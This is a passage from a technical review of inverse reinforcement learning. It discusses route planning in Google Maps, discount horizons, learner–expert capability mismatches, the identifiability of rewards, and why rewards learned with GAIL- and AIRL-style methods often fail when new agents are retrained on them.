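Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, say that all methods of this kind have the same problem, because a trajectory outside the sample can be more probable than the demonstration. They test each proposed change to the weights by running the optimal-control solver that will later use them. If the resulting trajectory is no closer to the demonstration, in features or in cost, they try a smaller step. In three simulated tasks with obstacles, the method converged in six rounds or fewer. The same solver had generated the demonstrations, so these results can't show whether the weights would work with a different solver.

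### Ten careful steps, then the best route

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) applied IRL to a road network with 200 million states. They trained on 110 million recorded trips and tested on another 10 million. Their largest reward model had 360 million parameters, including a separate adjustment for each road segment. Training took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

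Their planner, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), combines an expensive soft-optimal policy with a cheap search for the best route:

1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to find the highest total reward from every road segment to the destination.
2. Starting from these values, apply the maximum-entropy method's backward update H times.
3. Follow the resulting random policy for H steps, then take the highest-reward route for the rest of the trip.

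At H = 0, the planner always takes the best route, as in maximum-margin planning. At H = 1, it is the model in Ziebart and colleagues' comparison where each choice depends on the best route that follows it. With unlimited H, it becomes the maximum-entropy method.

Unlike that method, RHIP ignores how many good routes lie beyond its finite horizon. Suppose a driver uses two roads equally often, and that beyond the horizon the first road splits into eight equally good routes while the second continues as one. Without a penalty, the maximum-entropy method would give each of the nine routes the same probability, so it needs a penalty of ln 8 ≈ 2.08 on the first road to match the driver, while RHIP needs none. If a navigation service then picks the highest-reward route, the maximum-entropy weights always send the driver down the second road, while RHIP's weights leave the two roads tied.

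A finite horizon also keeps the maximum-entropy sum over routes from diverging. Without one, if every junction offers two onward roads, the number of routes doubles with each segment, so the sum is finite only if each segment's reward is below −ln 2, or about −0.69. Barnes and colleagues proved a general version of this condition and saw large jumps in the training loss when rewards came close to zero.

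In nine metropolitan areas, they measured how often the highest-reward route exactly matched the driver's route:

| Planner in training | Linear reward | One reward per road segment | Neural network plus segment rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best route only (H = 0) | 42.4% | 48.5% | 46.8% |
| One random step (H = 1) | 45.2% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 49.3% | 50.3% |
| Maximum entropy (unlimited H) | 45.2% | 49.2% | 50.1% |

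Planning carefully over the whole trip did not help in these tests. The average car trip covers about 100 road segments, but a horizon of ten steps gave the highest accuracy and trained 70 per cent faster than the maximum-entropy method. The horizon improved accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points (p = 0.051). Barnes and colleagues suggest that people consider many routes over a short distance and approximate the rest. If so, the planner that needs less computation would also model the driver better.

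Most of the improvement came from the larger reward model. Worldwide, the final system matched 49.6 per cent of car trips exactly, up from 42.8 per cent using travel time plus hand-tuned penalties. The paper reports this as a relative gain of 15.9 per cent, and reports a gain of 24.1 per cent for scooters and other two-wheelers in the test areas.

Some of the learned rewards compensate for map errors rather than describe travellers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked a usable road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large positive adjustment for that road, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. If someone corrected the data but kept the old rewards, the adjustment would make the road too attractive.

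### Horizons shorter than the expert's

Shortening the horizon for the whole plan can help even when computing time isn't a constraint. Under a long horizon, a mistaken reward in one place can change decisions far away. A shorter horizon limits that influence, which is how it can reduce overfitting. The bound from Xu and colleagues adds the loss from ignoring distant rewards, given earlier, to a term for limited data that grows with the planner's discount factor γ̂:

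2R_max/(1 − γ̂)² · √( log(|S||Π|/δ) / (2N) )

Here R_max is the largest reward, N is the number of demonstrated actions, |S| is the number of states, |Π| is the number of policies the planner could return, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Raising γ̂ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first factor by 100.

Xu and colleagues also argue that |Π| grows with γ̂, from one policy at γ̂ = 0 to nearly all policies as γ̂ approaches 1. This holds only if every candidate reward favours the same immediate action in each state, which their definition doesn't require. Without that restriction, a planner with γ̂ = 0 can return any policy, given a reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for the others. The count therefore doesn't explain the benefit for an algorithm that can choose any such reward, and the experiments are better evidence.

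The true discount factor in those experiments was 0.99. Xu and colleagues ran two IRL algorithms on grids of up to 15 by 15 states and on tasks where the reward depended on nearby objects. They counted the states in which the learned policy's action differed from the expert's. With limited data, the count generally fell as γ̂ increased, reached a minimum below 0.99, and then rose sharply.

The best horizon depended on the amount of data. With very few demonstrations it was fairly long, because planning ahead helped the algorithm predict the right action in unvisited states. It was much shorter with a moderate number, then lengthened again as more data reduced the overfitting. The true discount factor was never the best choice within the range Xu and colleagues tested, but its disadvantage should disappear as the data become more complete. A designer can choose γ̂ by cross-validation, as they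 did. They set aside a fifth of the demonstrated actions, tried 20 discount factors, and kept the one whose policy best predicted the rest. The results were close to those from the best choice in hindsight.

With plenty of data, one of the two algorithms did well even at very short horizons because it could match the expert's action in each state separately. A reward learned this way may be little more than a record of those actions, which is a poor basis for planning somewhere new.

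### Using the weights with another planner

These results support using learned weights with the same planner that was used to learn them. Xu and colleagues tested each reward with the horizon that produced it, and Mehrdad and colleagues chose their weights by running the solver that would use them. In both cases, errors the planner makes in training can cancel when the same planner runs on similar problems, as in the earlier table of two route planners.

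A change of discount factor can undo this. The earlier recipe for rewards that explain the same behaviour adds V(s) minus γ̂ times the next state's V at each step. With γ̂ = 0.9 as the discount factor, these terms sum to a fixed amount, so they don't affect the best policy. If the same reward is used with a discount factor of 0.99, each step leaves an extra 0.09 times the next state's V. If one state has V = 100 and the rest have zero, each later visit to that state adds 9 to the reward. An algorithm that plans with 0.9 can't rule out this reward from the demonstrations.

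*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for behaviour models whose predictions don't change under such additions, the error in the reward isn't guaranteed to be small even when the discount factor is only slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the reward. These are worst cases, and a preference for small or simple rewards may exclude many of them.

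The Google Maps results show that the planner used in training doesn't have to match the one used in the service. The service looks up stored rewards and returns the highest-reward route, as the H = 0 planner does, but training with that planner gave the worst accuracy for every type of reward. As in the two-action example, a planner that always returns one route can't match drivers who divide their trips between two. Some randomness in training helped, even though the service has none. Barnes and colleagues could rely on the resulting weights because they measured accuracy with the service's planner.

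Recent work on human behaviour treats the planner as something to learn from the data. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the planning depth vary from state to state, whereas RHIP uses a single horizon. They trained several policies on a shared reward, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps and estimating the value beyond them. A separate network set each policy's weight in each state. On held-out episodes, the mixture predicted 64.7 per cent of the actions of pedestrians crossing a road, compared with 54.9 per cent for a standard adversarial method. For drivers overtaking on a highway, the figures were 71.8 and 62.9 per cent.

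Kim and colleagues found that the shared reward was consistent with the one the standard method learned, so much of the improvement probably came from the planners and the way the network combined them. The network was trained directly on the participants' recorded actions, which would improve prediction even if its estimates of planning depth were wrong. Someone who reused only the reward would lose both the planners and the network.

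## The 2010s: when the learner cannot do what the expert does

A better planner doesn't help if the expert does something that the learner cannot do. Paul Christiano describes such a case in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a blog post that compares the 2004 algorithm with his own proposal. In his description, the outer loop looks for a rule that separates the human's play from everything the learner has tried, and the solver looks for a policy that the rule classifies as human. He points out that Abbeel and Ng assume the learner can optimise any linear reward as well as the human can.

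In Christiano's example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, and the learner cannot learn to collect one. The outer loop may then settle on the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. A learner trained on this rule may score very few points, even if it could match the human's score.

### Stars as the mark of a human

Suppose the two features are the score, from 0 to 1, and the number of stars collected per game. The human averages (0.8, 0.5), while the learner can reach any score from 0 to 1 but never collects a star. Starting at (0, 0), the projection method uses the weights (0.8, 0.5). The solver returns the policy with the highest score, (1, 0), and the mixture moves to (0.8, 0) by playing that policy in 80 per cent of games and scoring nothing in the rest. No attainable policy comes closer to the human's averages, and a distance of 0.5 remains.

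The mixture is a reasonable imitation because it matches the human's average score. But the next weights are μ_E − μ̄ = (0, 0.5), which reward only stars. Every policy the learner can find earns zero reward under these weights, so retraining may produce a policy with any score from 0 to 1. Christiano's warning therefore applies to a retrained policy but not to the mixture.

When the learner cannot match the expert's feature counts μ_E, the attainable policy with the nearest counts is optimal for the projection method's final weights. Other policies can be equally optimal, and in the star example all of them are. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) models a learner whose own constraints rule out the teacher's counts as matching the nearest counts it can attain, under a chosen measure of distance.

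Syed and Schapire's game gives a weaker guarantee on the score. The learner trails the human by 0.5 on stars whatever it does, so v*, the largest lead it can secure on every feature at once, is −0.5. A score of 0.3 is enough to meet this bound, because it also trails the human's by 0.5. Even the mixed policy could therefore lose more than half of the human's score and still satisfy the guarantee.

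A maximum-entropy loop changes each weight by a multiple of the gap in its feature count. The gap in stars is 0.5 in every round, so the star weight grows without limit, as it did for the solver that explores at random. A ridge penalty λ stops the growth when 0.5 − λw = 0, or w = 0.5/λ. The weight is then 5 for λ = 0.1 and 50 for λ = 0.01, so it depends on the designer's choice of penalty as much as on the human's behavior.

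This weight can be misleading. Suppose that each game offers two separate choices, whether to go for a single point and whether to pick up a star. A soft-optimal learner capable of both would match the human's star rate of 50 per cent with a star weight of zero, because a learner indifferent to stars picks them up half the time. With λ = 0.1, the learner that can't collect stars ends up with a weight of 0.90 for the point and 5 for the star. The problem doesn't show in its behaviour, because the star weight cannot affect a learner that never gets a star. But if a more capable learner later trains on the same weights, it collects the star in 99 per cent of games, and when it has to choose between the star and the point, it chooses the star 98 per cent of the time.

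### Changing the demonstration

Christiano's remedy is to change how the human plays. The human inspects the rule the outer loop has found, either by reading the weights or by playing and watching what triggers the verdict "human", and then tries to score as highly as possible while passing for the learner. In the example, this means ignoring the stars. The outer loop trains a new rule on the new demonstrations, and the process repeats. If the human now averages (0.8, 0), the star gap is zero and the star weight stays at its initial value.

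The remedy works in this example if the human can do without stars. If the human wants stars, leaving them out removes that preference from the data, and a later learner that can collect them has no reason to. Christiano expects the general problem to be much harder, because the learner may move through the game in ways a human would find hard to copy. He suggests that the human could direct an avatar with instructions such as "move to point X", or that gradient descent could find a trajectory near the human's that still fools the rule. He reports no tests of either idea. He also notes that researchers already do something similar when they pick tasks their systems can manage.

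In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano argues that a system that fails to imitate its demonstrator is at least unlikely to pursue an adversarial goal. His argument is plausible for the mixture, but less so for a policy retrained on a star weight of 5, which would pursue a goal the human may never have had.

A demonstrator may also need to adapt when the learner can't perceive everything that matters. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent moves left or right at every step, and the learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal demonstrator goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, earning 0.75 per step. A learner that matches how often the demonstrator visits the middle cell may choose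 the mirror-image policy instead and earn −0.75. If the demonstrator alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, it earns only 0.25 per step, but the learner's worst case improves to −0.25.

Haug and colleagues bound the loss from such a mismatch by the "teaching risk" times the largest distance between any two policies' feature counts. The teaching risk is the length of the part of the true weights that the learner's features cannot express, when the true weights have length 1. In the five-cell example it is 1, the maximum, because the only cell the learner recognises has zero reward. Haug and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone cannot give a reasonable guarantee in general, and propose that the teacher also give the learner new features.

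### The solver as a theory of the expert

In the star example, the learner's limits distort the estimate of the human's preferences. A similar error can occur when the human has limits that the solver lacks. In the earlier route example, training with the exact solver gave a weight of 1.386, and training with the five-segment planner gave 2.773. If the driver looks only five segments ahead, 2.773 is the correct weight and the exact solver causes the error. The right solver for learning the expert's preferences is therefore one that plans as the expert does.

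Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether behaviour can reveal how the expert plans. They define a planner as a function that turns a reward into a policy, and they assume that the observer knows the human's policy perfectly. A planner and a reward explain that policy if the planner returns it when given the reward. Any reward can explain the policy when paired with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. Without assumptions about the planner, an agent that acts on a reward inferred this way may incur at least half of the worst possible regret.

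An obvious reply is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, three useless explanations are hard to beat:

- The planner ignores the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the human does and 0 for anything else.
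- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the human does and 0 for anything else.

A program for any of these explanations needs little more than a description of the policy. Every other explanation contains that description too, since running its planner on its reward reproduces the policy. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimize it adds almost nothing to the program. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person who pursues a goal from one who has the opposite goal but always acts against it.

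The argument requires a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative support, that a realistic account of human planning is more complex than the useless explanations. Such an account would have to explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The sign reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and they hope that a few will be enough.

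Observing more situations helps only partly. On the four-segment road, the driver takes the long route on 64 per cent of trips if the exact solver is the right model of how the driver plans, and on 75 per cent if the five-segment planner is. This difference is enough to choose between the two planners, provided the driver plans the same way on both roads. It can't rule out a driver who dislikes long routes and systematically picks the worse option.

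### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the demonstrator's planner along with the reward. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. Their planner was a value iteration network, a neural network that contains an adjustable approximation of value iteration. Because the network is differentiable, gradient descent can fit the planner to demonstrations when the rewards are known, or fit the rewards when the planner is known.

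They tested two ways to deal with the ambiguity. One used 7,000 tasks with known rewards to train the planner, then held it fixed and inferred the rewards of 1,000 others. The other used no known rewards. It first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrated policies.

The tasks were 14 by 14 gridworlds with seven rewarded squares. Six simulated demonstrators chose the best action according to their own calculations. One was optimal, one planned only a short way ahead, two discounted the future inconsistently, and two over- or underestimated the chance that a move would go as intended. Six noisy versions chose better actions with higher probability. Shah and colleagues planned optimally with each inferred reward and recorded how much true reward the resulting policy collected, as a percentage of the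 maximum. This is a test of retraining with an accurate solver. Averaging their results over the demonstrators gives:

| Planner used to infer the reward | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Network, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes a noisy demonstrator | 75% | 85% | 80% |
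| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% | 86% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate planner far outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. They base this on the results for an optimal demonstrator, where the exact planner's reward achieved 98.1 per cent, compared with a reported 86.9 and 86.2 per cent for the two learning methods. However, their detailed results list 86.2 for a variant that alternates between planner and reward, and 88.5 for the second method as they describe it.

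The averages support the conclusion only for demonstrators without noise. With the same assumption of optimality, replacing the exact planner with the network lowered performance by 9 percentage points, and learning the biases recovered almost none of that loss. With noisy demonstrators, the network's inaccuracy lowered performance by about 1 point, while the wrong assumption about noise lowered it by around 40. Shah and colleagues did not report results for an exact planner that allows for noise, which might have beaten all five methods.

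They also measured how well each planner and its inferred reward predicted the demonstrator's actions when the rewards stayed the same but the walls moved. For the optimal demonstrator, the method that predicted best obtained almost none of the true reward:

| Method | Actions predicted | True reward obtained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network, planner and reward learned from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
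| Network, first trained to plan optimally | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

Accuracy is hard to achieve here because several actions are often equally good. Still, the top row is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Training from scratch doesn't require high numbers to represent desirable squares, so the network can use the inferred reward as an arbitrary code for where the demonstrator goes. This code works with that network but is nearly useless to an optimal planner.

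### Small errors in the behavioural model

Any model of how people plan will be at least slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examined which errors the standard models tolerate, but its method could only tell whether a learned reward was equivalent to the true one. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measured the size of the error. Their measure removes differences between two rewards that don't affect how they rank policies, scales both rewards to the same length, and halves the remaining distance. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that makes all policies equally good is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't, and two unrelated rewards are typically about 0.7 apart.

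Skalse and Abate's result about slightly wrong discount factors also covers transition probabilities. However small the error in either, no bound below 0.5 holds for the error in the reward. They illustrate a wrong transition model with a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these outcomes. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. With matching values for the other directions, the two rewards produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid where every move succeeds, the first reward is higher for going right and the second is higher for going left. This example needs a reward that depends on where each move ends up, so it can't arise when the reward uses only features of the current state, as Abbeel and Ng's does.

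Some errors are harmless by this measure. If the model is wrong only about how random the expert is, the learned reward still ranks all policies correctly.

The result closest to solver error is Skalse and Abate's proof that, for any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, two nearly opposite rewards can lead to almost the same policy. In the route example, weights of 0.01 and −0.01 produce long-route shares of 50.25 and 49.75 per cent, but an ordinary planner given these weights makes opposite choices. The earlier bound of b/λ on the error in the weights still holds, since a change of 0.02 is small in that sense, but an error within the bound is sure to preserve the ranking of policies only when the weights are large compared with the error. Requiring rewards to have a minimum length doesn't help in general, because most of the length can come from terms that have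 no effect on behaviour.

In this analysis, a single pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that a designer could avoid some of these pairs by restricting the set of possible rewards, as long as it still includes the true one. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, finds that without misspecification, the ambiguity of the reward causes no problem in the environment where it was learned, but the learned reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a new one. It also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors that shrank as the models improved.

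A correct model may not be enough when people discount the future inconsistently, for example by preferring $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but $100 now to $110 tomorrow. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that such people's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. Missing data can also make good decisions look like mistakes. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that medical records may omit something a doctor saw, and look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions appear optimal.

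A person's bias sometimes helps an observer infer their rewards. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards of different sizes lie near a hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a condition under which a mistaken model of the expert does limited harm. If a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment considered, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual estimation error. An expert who is slightly more random than the learner assumes can meet this condition, because the difference only rescales the reward. A driver who plans five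 segments ahead does not meet it, because an exact solver needs half the true weight to explain the driver's choices on the ten-segment road and the full weight on the four-segment road.

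## 2016–2026: a few policy steps per reward update, and rewards that fail on retraining

A learner may need millions of steps of practice to optimise a single reward, even if it can do everything the expert does, and a nested loop repeats that training after every change of the weights. From 2016 onwards, the most popular methods alternated small changes to the reward with small improvements to the policy, instead of optimising the policy fully for each reward. The policy trained this way often matches the expert. But when researchers froze the final reward and trained a new agent on it, the new agent often did much worse, even in the environment where the expert had given the demonstrations. Some learned rewards did work for new agents, and comparing them with the failures helps to separate the effect of incomplete optimisation from other causes.

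### Two adversarial methods

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, replaces the weighted list of features with a classifier. This classifier, the discriminator, is a neural network that takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they come from the expert rather than the learner. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
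2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates these records from the demonstrations slightly better.
3. Improve the policy by a small step, using a reward that is higher where D is higher.

The best possible discriminator against a given learner is

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ(s, a))

where ρ_E and ρ are the frequencies with which the expert and the learner take action a in state s. In the earlier route example, the expert takes the long route on 80 per cent of trips. While the learner takes it on 50 per cent, D is 0.62 for the long route and 0.29 for the short one, so the reward favours the long route. If the learner overshoots to 90 per cent, the values become 0.47 and 0.67, and the reward favours the short route. When the learner matches the expert exactly, D is ½ for both routes and the reward is constant. These swings do the learner little harm, because each one pushes it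 back towards 80 per cent. But an ordinary planner retrained on the final discriminator could always take the long route, always take the short one, or have no preference, depending on when the loop stopped.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward because it ends up at ½ everywhere. Their alternative, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the discriminator a fixed form:

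D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s))

The learner's own action probability π(a|s) is known, so training only has to find f. The policy's reward, log D − log(1 − D), simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). On average this equals f plus the policy's entropy, which is what a soft-optimal policy maximises. When the learner matches the expert and D is ½, f equals log π_E(a|s), the log of the expert's action probability, so it doesn't vanish. In the route example, f is ln 0.8 for the long route and ln 0.2 for the short one. The difference is ln 4 ≈ 1.386, the same weight that exact maximum-entropy training gives.

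Setting AIRL's formula equal to the best discriminator shows what f is before the learner has caught up:

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( d_E(s) / d(s) )

Here d_E(s) and d(s) are the frequencies with which the expert and the learner visit state s. In a task with a single choice, the last term is zero, and a fully trained discriminator gives the right f however poor the learner is. In longer tasks, the term raises f in states that the learner visits less often than the expert does, and it is zero only when the two frequencies match. The data don't constrain f in states that neither visits. Fu and colleagues' argument that AIRL performs maximum-entropy IRL also requires a policy that is already optimal for the current f.

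GAIL and AIRL imitate the expert about equally well. Fu and colleagues gave each method 50 demonstrations on four simulated tasks. On a four-legged robot, GAIL scored 1,359 and AIRL 1,239, compared with the expert's 1,538.

### Solving to completion or a little at a time

*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains why a reward learned through gradual updates may fail on retraining. If the solver fully optimises a policy for every candidate reward, each round shows whether that reward produces a policy that matches the expert. When the loop stops because the policy matches, retraining on the final reward repeats the last solve and should give a similar policy. Full optimisation doesn't guarantee a match, as the projection method's changing weights showed.

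With gradual updates, the final policy results from training on thousands of successive rewards. A robot may have learned to stand from an early reward and to walk from a later one, while the last reward only corrected its stride. The loop never tests whether the last reward could train a robot that can't stand yet.

Few people solve the inner problem to completion on such tasks because it takes too many simulation steps. Sapora and colleagues made one policy update per reward update, using ten time steps from each of 2,048 simulated robots, or about 20,000 steps. Their 2,441 reward updates therefore took about 50 million steps, as many as training the expert once. Running 50 million steps after every reward update would have taken about 122 billion steps in total.

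### New agents trained on finished rewards

Sapora and colleagues ran a GAIL-style loop with 100 expert trajectories on four simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper, two-legged Walker, four-legged Ant and Humanoid. They then trained new agents on the final rewards in the same environments. The new Ant agent scored below zero under the true reward. The Hopper, Walker and Humanoid agents stopped improving well below the expert's level, and the researchers suspect that more training would not have helped.

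They proposed three fixes. The first is a buffer of trajectories from all past policies, so that the discriminator keeps learning from poor early behaviour after the learner has improved. The second is an ensemble of five discriminators, each with its own learner. Averaging their outputs reduces the effect of any one discriminator wrongly assigning a high reward to an unvisited state. The third is to replace the learner with an untrained one at random moments, often early in training and rarely towards the end.

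To compare the repairs, they measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards on Ant, over the states that the learner visited:

| Version of the loop | One learner | Five learners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No repairs | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Buffer only | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Resets only | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Everything except the buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Everything except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Everything | 0.41 | 0.67 |

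Resets made the largest difference. A reset turns part of the loop into a retraining test, because the reset agent has to learn from the current reward and the discriminator can correct the reward wherever that agent goes wrong. A larger reward network lowered the correlation, so the problem was probably not a lack of capacity. The correlations in the table don't directly measure how well new agents would do, since a reward can correlate poorly with the true one and still have the same best policies. But Sapora and colleagues found that new agents trained on the repaired rewards performed much better.

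A similar failure occurred with a much simpler reward. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated robot arm a known reward for completing a task and tried to learn a second reward for how it should move. The second reward was for moving the gripper at a set speed in one experiment, and for keeping the total size of the motor commands at a set level in the other. They used AIRL with 60,000 expert trajectories. The agent trained alongside the learned reward completed the task and moved as intended. A new agent, trained on the known reward plus the learned one, completed the task but did not move as intended. In the speed experiment, the correlation between the learned and true second rewards was 0.18.

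Inside the loop, Glazer and colleagues scaled the learned reward by the agent's progress on the task, so it had little influence early on. New agents received it at full strength from the start, which complicates this comparison because they didn't optimise quite the same objective.

They then varied the demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from experts on five targets of one task, new agents reached 82 to 93 per cent of the intended speed on new targets, but only 20 to 50 per cent on other tasks. When they came from experts on six tasks with five targets each, the reward worked on a task that had not appeared in training. The new agent's average speed was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for an expert and 0.32 for an agent trained only to complete the task. The learned reward's correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88.

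These better rewards came from the same gradual updates, with the same change of scale between the loop and the new agent, so neither feature is enough to make a reward useless. Varied demonstrations prevent the discriminator from relying on details of one task, and they also expose it to more states.

### More training inside the loop

Incomplete solving is not the only problem. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found that giving the learner more training between reward updates made results worse in one environment. They studied rewards learned from preferences, where a person picks the better of two short clips of behaviour. In their experiments, a program with access to the true reward replaced the person. The clips come from an agent that trains on the learned reward while the comparisons accumulate.

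On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they used 2,000 comparisons and varied the agent's total training between 1 million and 8 million steps. They learned ten rewards at each setting and trained five new agents on each reward. More training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, so the reward was learned from few examples of the bad movements that every new agent starts with. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good.

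This result is compatible with the case for complete solving, because McKinney and colleagues gave extra steps to an agent that was already improving, whereas solving from scratch sends an untrained agent through the bad states again in every round. Sapora and colleagues' resets helped, which also suggests that starting over matters more than training for longer. New agents don't always decline, though, and McKinney and colleagues saw no decline in a 10 by 10 grid world, even though a standard measure of distance from the true reward increased.

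Another of their grid worlds shows that a learned reward can fail even with an accurate solver. A wall divided its 400 cells into an inside room with high rewards and an outside room with low ones. The agent in the loop mostly stayed inside, so few clips showed the outside, and a single reward network sometimes gave unvisited outside cells a higher reward than any inside cell. McKinney and colleagues computed the soft-optimal policy for each learned reward directly, so neither a weak solver nor slow learning can explain why the policy for a single network's reward sometimes earned almost nothing under the true reward. When the learned reward was the average of five networks, the new policy was at least as good as the agent from the loop in all 20 runs.

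A reward can also work after a moderate amount of retraining but fail when retraining continues for longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a method for correcting a flawed reward with feedback. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the method had used while correcting the reward. The paper recommends using the same number of steps in both cases. Limiting the solver this way protects the new policy, but it gives up one of the main reasons to keep a reward, which is to train a stronger agent later.

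### Good rewards that are hard to learn from

A new agent can also fail on a reward whose best policy is the right one. Suppose a long corridor has a single reward at the far end. An agent that starts by moving at random receives no signal until it happens to reach the end. Reward shaping can help by adding a term to the reward for each move from s to s′:

r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function of the state. As in the earlier recipe for rewards that explain the same behaviour, the added terms sum to a fixed amount, so the best policies stay the same. If Φ is the value of each state under the best policy, each step towards the end of the corridor earns a shaped reward of zero and each step back earns a negative reward, so the agent only has to look one step ahead.

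The outer loop does not favor rewards with helpful shaping. Shaping changes the expert's value and the learner's by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gap that the outer loop reduces. An exact solver can find an optimal policy without shaping, and a half-trained learner inside the loop may have already learned the hard part of the task under an earlier reward.

Sapora and colleagues therefore searched for Φ separately. They trained a new agent with each of 64 random variations of a shaping function, then moved the function towards the variations that led to the fastest learning. Repeating this for 300 generations took 19,200 training runs, so the method is practical only where simulation takes little compute. With shaping, new agents matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues also tried the expert's own value estimates as Φ, which helped on Ant but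 slowed learning on the other three robots. They suggest that these estimates are accurate only in states that the expert visits, whereas a new agent spends its time in other states.

Sapora and colleagues also tested agents in changed environments, where 5 per cent of actions were random or the robots' limbs had different lengths. Shaping improved the final scores as well as the speed of learning. Since shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, the higher final scores imply that the solver had failed to find good policies for the unshaped reward. However, they added shaping only to repaired rewards, so their experiments don't show how much it would help with the rewards that originally failed.

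*GRACE* (2025) describes a clearer case. A language model reads demonstrations from BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, and writes the reward as a computer program. The programs identified the task with high accuracy, but some failed to train an agent because they gave it too little guidance along the way. When the researchers asked the language model to add shaping terms to provide that guidance, new agents learned faster and performed much better.

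### Rewards for a changed environment

Ambiguity about shaping can't explain failures in the original environment, but it matters once the environment changes. AIRL's f is a shaped reward that credits each action according to how good it was in the training environment, and the same action may lead to a different state in a new environment.

Fu and colleagues therefore write f as the sum of g(s), which depends only on the state, and γh(s′) − h(s), which can absorb the shaping. Only g then needs to be transferred to the new environment. They show that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, and the states are sufficiently connected.

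In random decision processes with 16 states and four actions, g recovered the true reward. Under new transition probabilities, a policy optimised for g performed as well as one optimised for the true reward. A version without the restriction to states did only slightly better than random actions. These results are good evidence about ambiguity but little evidence about gradual updating, because Fu and colleagues solved these small problems with soft value iteration.

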